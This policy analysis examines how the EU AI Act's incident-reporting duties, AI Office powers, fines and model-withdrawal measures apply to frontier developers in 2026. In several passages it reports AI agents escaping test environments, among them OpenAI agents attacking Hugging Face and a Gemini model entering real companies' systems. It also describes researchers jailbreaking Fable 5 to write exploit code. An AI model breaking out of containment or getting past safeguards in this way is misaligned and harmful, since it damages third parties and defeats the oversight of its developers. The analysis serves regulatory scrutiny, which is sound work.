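Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and that its agents also got into other outside systems. According to Soares, Google also disclosed, on 18 September, that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, having taken them to be within the test's scope.

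OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". It locked away the research model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and promised stricter isolation for tests. It published this response on 26 August, two days after the AI Office sent its first formal requests, so those requests can hardly have caused it.

### What companies must report, and when

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds deadlines, which run from the day a company learns that its model was involved.

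| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

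The five-day deadline fits the summer's incidents best. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, which gave it until 29 July. Commission officials said both companies had informed them before going public, which OpenAI did on 21 July and Anthropic on 30 July, according to a report carried by Euronext. If these briefings counted as first reports, OpenAI met the deadline and Anthropic either met it or narrowly missed it.

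OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident from May. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. If the OpenAI team that noticed unauthorised internet access in late May also knew about RubyGems, the five-day reporting deadline would have passed in early June. If OpenAI discovered the RubyGems contact only when it reviewed its records after the July attack, it would have passed in late July or August.

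OpenAI has at least two possible defences. It could argue that the contact with RubyGems did too little damage to count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition requires actual harm, not just access to an outside service. It could also argue that it was not the model's provider under the Act, because the model was a research model that it never placed on the market. The Commission evidently disagrees, but it has not issued a formal decision.

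The timing also complicates a fine, because the incident happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The Commission would probably have to argue that OpenAI's failure to report continued after that date.

A bigger weakness of the duty is that the deadlines start only when a company knows what its model did. Anthropic's first incident went unnoticed for about three months, during which the company had nothing to report. A company that searches its test records carefully will find more incidents and face more deadlines than one that doesn't, which gives companies a reason not to look. The AI Office can reduce this incentive by asking companies how they monitor their tests, but it cannot set a deadline for reporting an incident nobody has found.

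Companies may also be slow to tell governments about known incidents. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The EU's deadlines would clearly improve on that delay if companies met them.

### Requests for information, but no findings

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

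In these requests, the Commission asked companies how they protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission did not name the recipients at first.

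Sources differ on when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had already demanded information from both. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) added on 12 October that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter an investigation on 14 October. Bloomberg later dated the requests about the incidents to October. Rapporteur, a news site, reported in November that the Commission had asked for more.

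The Commission probably sent three rounds of requests. It sent general requests in August, asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents by 9 October, and put further questions to them in November. The second round is the least certain, because the topics Virkkunen listed in October are almost the same as those in the August requests, and she may have been naming two of the original recipients. However, a separate request seems more likely, because Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, reports that the requests concerned the two incidents and that the AI Office sent them because documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

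The Commission's November questions were more specific. According to Uuk, citing Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. That question is relevant to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that month.

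*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. Bloomberg cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

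As of 6 December, the Commission had asked questions and received answers, but it had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company had broken the law. Even if it opens proceedings, it must give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The companies' best argument is that these models were still in testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. He thinks lawmakers never foresaw this problem.

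A Commission official who spoke anonymously to Euronews partly agreed, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. Bot Mutiny reports that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a lab.

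The comparison explains why Europeans might want the Act to apply, but it is not a legal basis. The model duties depend on supplying a model. Nobody supplied anything to Hugging Face, and affecting the market is not the same as supplying a model. The exception for tests in real-world conditions probably doesn't help the Commission, because the Act defines such a test as one that a company runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and an accident does not fit that description well.

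The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale, because the testing exemption would then have ended. An internal research model led the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI says that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private data from the platform. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) described Sol as OpenAI's flagship. Two of Anthropic's three incidents involved named Claude models, and the third involved an internal one. If any of the named models was available in Europe when its incident happened, its provider already had duties to assess risks and keep the model secure.

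Stanciuc mentions another possible basis: the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This fits the Commission's view that the duties cover a model's whole life. That argument would work fairly well for a model that was later released, but Scannell's reading is probably stronger for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release.

The AI Office may not need to win this argument to get results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra soon after the summer's incidents, and the Office can ask how the model's risk assessment accounted for them. If OpenAI ignored evidence that similar models break out of tests, it would have failed in its duties for GPT-6 Astra, a model the Act clearly covers. Such a case could lead to better safeguards, though it would not hold OpenAI responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

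### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office's main powers over model providers are in Articles 91, 92 and 93, and Article 101 adds fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as an escalating sequence.

**Article 91** lets the Office demand the documents a company must already have under the Act, such as its technical documentation, and any other information the Office needs to check compliance. In the Hugging Face case, that could include OpenAI's records of what its staff noticed in May. This is the only power the Office has used so far.

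Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the information it has is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can require access to the model, including its source code. For example, the Office could test whether GPT-6.2 Astra tries to leave a properly isolated environment. Before demanding access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

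Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so a worrying news report alone is not enough.

Companies can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Binding commitments may be the most useful response to the summer's incidents. OpenAI could commit to isolating its tests to a certain standard, having people watch the riskiest ones and stopping a test if an agent reaches the internet. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made a proposal similar to Soares's, which was to cut off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Pandit also warned that a company can respond to a restriction by claiming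 to have shut down the model and moved to another. A commitment that covered all of a company's tests would avoid this.

**Article 101** adds the fines, with the 3% maximum for model providers. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% limit there too. The 1% figure appears in Article 99, for misleading national authorities and the bodies that certify products. With a lower maximum for refusals, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper to refuse an answer than to give a damaging one.

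The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. OpenAI plainly did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a case would probably depend on proving negligence. The Commission's best evidence would be that an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet in May and that the company resumed testing in July without understanding what had happened. The same question arises under the EU's product liability rules. Gianmarco Gori pointed out to Soares that these rules let a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether that argument is enough, or whether a regulator should look at what the company did to prevent it.

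### How large a fine could be

A maximum fine would be a lot of money, though less impressive beside what AI companies spend. Christoph estimates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Alphabet reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so the maximum in dollars would be

0.03 × $403 billion ≈ $12.1 billion.

It spent about $91 billion on capital investment that year, mainly on servers and data centres. The largest possible fine would equal about seven weeks of that spending.

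The maximum fine is smaller relative to spending when a developer spends more than it earns. Suppose a company has a turnover of €30 billion and spends €60 billion a year. Its maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €900 million, which is less than six days of spending. The fine is also based on turnover in the previous financial year. If the company's turnover has tripled since then, the maximum is only 1% of its current turnover.

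The fine could be far below the maximum, since the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The company can also challenge it at the EU's Court of Justice. If being a few months ahead of its rivals is worth billions, a company might treat even a large fine as a business cost. A formal finding could still hurt the company, for example by helping victims sue or by making European customers nervous.

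### Staff and expert advice

When the Office gained its powers, Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. The first requests went to more than 30 companies, so the unit had about one person per company, and each company may have several models. Not all of these models carry systemic risk, and other parts of the Office can help. But reviewing the records of a single incident like the one at OpenAI, which involved about 1,200 agents over two months, could occupy much of the unit.

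Pour Demain, a non-profit that works on AI policy, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is more than four times the size of the evaluation unit, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs. A supervisor that only reaches an adequate size in 2030 will have missed many generations of models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the Office needs more resources, more expertise and political backing to act immediately.

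The Scientific Panel supplies some of the missing expertise. According to the European Commission, it has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, are members. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. According to Euronews, the experts warned that leading companies' security and safety practices were inadequate and that many incidents might go unreported.

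The panel can also push the Office to act. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a simple majority can issue an alert about a systemic risk, which lets the Office use its powers to request information, evaluate models and request measures. With 60 members, that takes 31 votes. The panel can ask for an information request with the support of only a third of its members, or 20. These powers are valuable if the Commission is reluctant to confront a large American company, but the panel advises part-time and cannot replace permanent staff who know each developer's systems.

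Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models. The whistleblower channel may be the most important for test escapes, because OpenAI employees were the first to know about the message board, and an outside regulator had no other way to learn of it in May.

### Before harm or after it

So far the AI Office has acted after the fact. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 10 July, and the Office sent its first formal requests 45 days later, to companies in general. If proceedings open in December, that will be five months after the break-in. Part of the delay is excusable, because the Office had no formal powers until August and needed some facts before it could accuse anyone. The US Federal Trade Commission sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic only in mid-October, so the EU was not unusually slow.

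A final decision will probably take much longer. Christoph regards the Digital Services Act as the closest precedent. The Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining its powers under that law, but no early case led to a fine in the first year. X received its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025, two years after the case began. If the OpenAI case takes as long, the models that attacked Hugging Face will be obsolete before it ends.

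The Office's powers are more useful for preventing the next incident. Article 91 does not require the Office to wait for harm, and its August questions about isolation were preventive for any company that had not yet had an escape. If a company's answer were poor, the Office could demand an evaluation and then require improvements before the next release. For that to work, the Office would have to judge the company's test environment quickly and be willing to act on what it finds. It is still disputed whether the Office can make demands about a model that is in testing.

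Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside AI companies' laboratories. A resident team could see a problem within hours, without waiting for a report. The Act does not clearly allow permanent inspectors, so the EU would probably need the companies' consent or a change in the law. Most of the important laboratories are also in the United States, whose government might object.

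An EU team on site at OpenAI would have made a difference only if it had understood what it was seeing and had the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI's own staff saw agents reach the internet in late May, and the company was still running the tests in July.

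## Whether the EU can keep a model off its market

The most severe measure the Commission can take against a model provider is to make it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has not yet done this. The closest comparable case was in June, when the US government made an American company withdraw its two best models everywhere, including in Europe.

### The American order of 12 June

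On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington (11:21 pm in Brussels), Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

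The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the document as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department often sends such letters about chip sales to specific buyers in China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The decision did not go through an interagency review, and S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress no review was needed.

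The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models became available again the next day.

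European customers therefore lost access to a three-day-old product for 19 days. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, argued during the shutdown that the short-term damage was modest, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and open models were only months behind. Businesses worried more about the lack of any warning or appeal. The head of the British AI company Faculty told Birchall (2026), in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, that almost nobody had taken the possibility of such a cut-off seriously.

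European governments could do little except ask Washington for access. A Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reports. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the EU raised the matter with the White House, and Washington told the UK there was "zero chance" of an exemption. On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

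ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, probably had no access to lose. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes an offer whose terms the two sides were still discussing in early June, although The Next Web says ENISA was among those cut off. ENISA joined the programme later, for defensive use only, and the trade site Techzine attributes the delay partly to the American order.

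The order also led Anthropic to train a new filter by the end of June. The filter blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to new models, staff to work with official testers and a significant allocation of computing power, partly building on earlier cooperation. Customers in Europe also got the stricter filter as a result of Anthropic's talks with the US government.

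### What the Commission would have to do

On 12 June the Commission could not have issued a similar order, because its powers over model providers did not take effect for another seven weeks. Today it would normally request information, evaluate the model and then decide on measures. Article 93 requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", so in theory the Commission could order one without an evaluation, but it would struggle to defend such a drastic order in court.

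The provider also has a right to be heard, which the Act borrows from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. That regulation gives a company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent to wait that long. A determined Commission could probably withdraw a model within weeks, but it has not acted that fast so far. More than three months after its first requests for information, it had not opened a formal case against anyone.

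A slower procedure has advantages. An evaluation would have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before anyone switched it off. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The EU's procedure fits that description better than the American one. However, if the technique had enabled attacks that no other model could perform, even two weeks would have been far too long.

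European authorities have moved quickly under other laws. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. The service returned four weeks later with more privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and age checks. Much as in June 2026, a sudden order led to a few weeks offline and some concessions. The Italian case also shows that a company can block its service in a single country, so withdrawing from the EU need not affect customers elsewhere.

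The main limit of the EU's power is that it covers only what American developers supply in Europe. The US government has authority over the developers themselves and can stop them from supplying anyone. The EU can't make them serve Europeans, as events in June showed, or stop them from using a model at home. If the Commission withdrew a model from the EU market because people might lose control of it, the same model would keep running in California.

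The US government's legal basis for the order may be weaker than Anthropic's quick compliance suggests. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. But Anthropic obeyed within hours, so the order had its effect before any court could rule on it.

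### Models that anyone can download

Withdrawal works differently for an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from some of its duties, but under Articles 53 and 54 these exemptions don't apply if the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
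|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security | No | Yes |

On paper, a Chinese developer of a top-tier open model has the same duties as OpenAI, but some of those duties are poorly suited to open models. Protecting the parameters from theft makes sense only until the developer publishes them, and the developer cannot monitor copies that run on other people's computers. The assessment before release therefore matters more for an open model, since it is the developer's last chance to withhold the parameters.

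Before a foreign provider places its model on the EU market, it must appoint in writing an authorised representative, which is a person or company in the EU. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Office why. This gives the Office a contact in Europe for a developer that has no staff there, but no control over how the developer trains its model in Beijing or Hangzhou. Failure to appoint a representative is at least an easy breach to prove.

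There is little public evidence that Chinese developers engage with the AI Office. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code of Practice. Several Chinese companies received binding requests for information, but this does not show that any of them answered. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone in Italy could still download the model.

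Many of these models may not reach the top tier in the first place. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the usual formula, its training compute comes to

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a third of the EU's threshold. Newer Chinese models are larger, and some have probably crossed it. For one that has not, the safety duties apply only if the Commission designates it.

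If the Commission did order a withdrawal, it would come up against the difference between stopping supply and getting a product back. In the Act's definitions, which are written for systems, withdrawal prevents further supply, while a recall aims to return a system to its provider or disable it for people who already have it. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 because every copy ran on computers under its control or its partners'. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. Over a one-gigabit connection, it takes

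(8 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (10^9 bits per second) = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours, to download. After that, the developer has no switch to turn off, and the owner of the copy can pass it on.

A withdrawal order would still have some effect. The developer would have to stop offering the model and any updates in the EU, and law-abiding European companies would probably stop building on it, though criminals would not. But removing one model may achieve little when similar ones remain. In the June episode, for example, one of the models that reproduced Amazon's demonstration was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

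The EU also has a reason not to be too strict with open models, which are among the few things the US government cannot switch off. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes from the shutdown that operators of critical services need viable alternatives to American models, and a downloaded copy is the cheapest one.

### Products that companies kept out of Europe

Companies sometimes keep products out of the EU without being ordered to. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models there, because of what it called the unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main concern was whether data protection law let it train on Europeans' posts. In 2024 Apple withheld Apple Intelligence features from iPhones in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to open its products to rivals. The features arrived in spring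 2025, about five months after their American launch.

These cases show that EU law can delay a product, but neither company blamed the duties for models with systemic risk. Those duties were not yet in force, and little of what they require would take a large developer long to prepare. Companies may also exaggerate how far the law prevents a launch, because voters and businesses complain to Brussels when they can't get a product.

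The most important delay of 2026 was due to safety concerns, not compliance costs. In April, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to a small group of mostly American organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws that the company considered a general release dangerous. Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use every day, yet no European institution could see the results. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, while OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its new models.

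According to IAPP, the Commission's spokesperson responded that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed", access to Mythos once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August. The threat may have helped, since Anthropic made its offer to ENISA before August. But it was legally doubtful, because the Office's powers over a model that its developer has not placed on the EU market are uncertain. The Commission was also threatening to obtain access to a model, rather than to order one off the market. The EU is poorly placed to threaten a company with exclusion while it is seeking access to that company's model.

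Later in June, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to DW. This was the second time that month that the US government had delayed Europeans' access to a frontier model.

### Whether the Commission would dare

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that enforcement of the Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his case, the EU could once regulate foreign technology companies because few people outside the field paid attention, but AI regulation no longer escapes notice. The US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic imperative, so it would see an order against OpenAI or Anthropic as a dispute between governments. Leicht concludes that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how AI is used within their borders.

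There is good evidence of American pressure. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December, weeks after the Commission fined X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology suppliers, says that the Commission weakened "buy European" rules in a June 2026 proposal because of pressure from Washington. Her claim is about public purchasing, not the AI Act.

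The EU's dependence on foreign technology makes the pressure more effective. Nolan cites EU figures that more than 80% of the bloc's technology and 70% of its cloud computing come from outside, and an estimate by Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, lags behind its American rivals. If the Commission withdrew a leading American model, European banks, researchers and cyber defenders would suffer much of the harm, as they did in June.

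Leicht's argument is less convincing about the model duties than about the Act as a whole. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the law, as he says, but the AI Omnibus, which lawmakers adopted after those threats, postponed the high-risk rules and did not change the model duties or their enforcement date. The Commission fined X a little over three months after Trump's tariff threat. Since August it has questioned more than 30 AI companies and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. These steps are minor compared with a withdrawal, so they show only that the pressure has not stopped the early stages of enforcement.

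The EU's best asset is the size of its market, which has about 450 million people. Anthropic says its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year, but without the EU's share or the starting point, it is hard to say how much a company would lose by leaving. Shamir suggests that Europe could gain more influence by hosting data centres, because developers are short of computing power. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. Hosting data centres would give companies a reason to lobby for Europe in Washington, but an American export order would bind them wherever their servers were.

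Much depends on whether Europeans have an alternative. In June they could switch to GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model, which is largely why the damage was small. If a developer refused to fix a serious fault, the Commission could likewise withdraw its model without much damage, as long as competitors offered something similar. Withdrawing a model that was well ahead of all the others would be far harder, and an AGI-level system from a single company would probably be that far ahead, at least for a while.

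## Whether companies apply the EU's rules worldwide

EU rules can affect what companies sell elsewhere, because a company that has to change a product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the changed product everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a 2020 book. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules where no law requires it, and de jure when other governments copy the rules. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already follows the EU's rules may lobby for similar ones at home so that local competitors have the same costs.

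### Bradford's five conditions

*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, an article in the Network Law Review, lists Bradford's conditions. The EU market must be large, and the EU must be able to design and enforce its rules. Those rules must be stricter than other countries' rules. What they regulate must be "inelastic", meaning that regulation does not drive it away. The product must also be indivisible, meaning that a company cannot easily make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

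Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied an extended version of the theory to the Commission's original proposal for the Act. They distinguish two effects of market size. The absolute size of the EU market determines whether a company stays in it, and its size relative to other markets helps determine whether the company sells the European version elsewhere. For example, a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would have ample reason to stay, but would hesitate to apply a European rule worldwide if it annoyed the customers who supply the other four fifths.

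Siegmann and Anderljung also expect EU rules to spread more in markets with a few large companies, which can all adopt the same practice without being undercut. Google and Facebook, for example, applied the EU's voluntary code on online hate speech worldwide. Frontier AI has few leading developers, and most of them have signed the Code of Practice. But they compete with Meta and the Chinese developers, which have not signed it.

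The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful. When the Code came out, Soder and Prović wrote in *From Code to Compliance* (2025) that its success would depend on political will and the institutional capacity to enforce it. The AI Office has a small staff and has not yet found any developer in breach. A company that doubts the Office will enforce a rule in Europe has little reason to follow it in other countries.

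The EU's rules are strict on paper. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that none outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. But the leading developers were already doing much of what the Code requires, which leaves less for the EU to export.

Inelasticity, meaning that the regulated market cannot easily move to escape a rule, holds fairly well inside Europe. A hedge fund can move its assets to avoid a financial rule, but people will not leave Europe to use a better AI model. The Act's model duties depend on where a company supplies a model, so a company cannot avoid them by moving its laboratory or data centre. Companies can still delay a European launch, as Meta and Apple did with earlier products. Customers outside Europe can also choose models that don't follow EU rules, and some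 would switch to them if the rules made a compliant model noticeably worse.

### What made data protection law spread

The usual example of a Brussels effect is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Alex Engler explains in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022) that many websites worldwide ask every visitor for consent to use their data because a separate process for Europeans would be harder to run.

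According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of an April 2026 article, Christoph argues that to comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect, store and process data. After that, they gained nothing by maintaining a weaker system for other countries.

In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) emphasise companies' financial reasons for complying with EU rules. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe, and regulators have fined it more than €2.5 billion under the GDPR, including €1.2 billion in a single decision in 2023. Mei and Broyde object to Bradford's suggestion that companies endorse European values when they comply. They are probably right about the motives, but her mechanism works just as well if companies only want to avoid fines.

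The GDPR also spread less completely than its reputation suggests. Mei and Broyde's own account of Meta's changes includes keeping European users' data in Europe, which treats Europeans differently from everyone else. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy documents of 11 AI companies from five countries. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and in February 2025 xAI moved its section on European privacy rights into an addendum.

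Other parts of the GDPR did spread beyond Europe. Five companies, including China's DeepSeek, identify the "data controller", a term from the GDPR. OpenAI introduced an opt-out from training after Italy's order against ChatGPT, and Tao and colleagues found it in both the European and general versions of the company's policy. They caution that such timing does not prove the cause. Still, the pattern makes commercial sense, because companies extended vocabulary and user settings that cost little and kept some legal rights regional.

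### Whether a model can have a European version

Siegmann and Anderljung's account of indivisibility comes down to a comparison of costs. A company that already has a compliant version for Europe will tend to sell it everywhere if

cost of keeping two versions > cost of extending the European version + profit lost outside Europe.

Suppose it costs €30 million a year to test, update and support a second version of a model. A rule that makes the model refuse more requests about pathogens might cost €2 million to extend outside Europe and €1 million in lost profit, so the company would apply it worldwide. A rule against helping with hacking might also block legitimate security work and lose the company €80 million in profit outside Europe, so it would pay for a second version. The company can send a report to the AI Office without sending it to other governments, at no extra cost.

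In Schwab and colleagues' summary, Christoph thinks companies can mostly comply with the Act through documentation, without changing their models. He argues that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and give full documentation only to European customers. This costs little because the company has already built the model, which is the expensive part. He makes an exception for frontier models, which may eventually need changes to the model itself. Even then, EU requirements could shape what developers do only if the EU specified them early enough.

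Iradukunda argued the opposite in October 2025, according to the same survey. The argument is that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model, and customising a model for each market costs so much that companies that sign the Code use it as their baseline worldwide.

The Code contains measures of both kinds, and some that fit neither description.

| Measure | What it changes | Can a company limit it to Europe? |
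|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data, or training the model to refuse requests | The model | Only by keeping a second version |
| Filters on requests and answers | Access to what the model can do | Yes |
| Release to vetted customers first | Access to the model | Yes |
| Safety framework, Model Report and incident reports | Documents | Yes, very cheaply |
| Testing, including by outsiders | What the company knows about the model | Hardly, since the results hold wherever it sells the same model |
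| Protecting the parameters from theft | Storage and staff access | Hardly, since a copy stolen in Texas is as dangerous as one stolen in Dublin |

Iradukunda is therefore right about much of the Code, including testing and security, which are hard to limit to Europe even though they don't change the model. But the claim is too strong for the Code as a whole. A company may also be able to make the risk acceptable with a filter instead of retraining the model, and it can switch the filter off outside Europe.

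A second version can also be cheap to train, because changing what a model refuses takes very little compute. Developers already sell versions with different safeguards, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic offers these versions to different customers, and a developer could similarly offer different versions in different countries.

The stronger reasons for selling a single version worldwide are commercial. Few legitimate customers want a model that helps with weapons, so a company gains little by selling one outside Europe. Selling two versions would also require the company to test and support both, and might damage its reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung mention the criticism of Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and expect AI companies' staff to protest against double standards.

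Companies may also have a legal reason to apply the EU's rules worldwide. The Commission treats a model that its provider trains further as the same model. An American version with weaker refusals might therefore count as the model sold in Europe. The provider would then have to assess that version's risks, because a pandemic started with its help in America would also reach Europe. No court has tested this reading.

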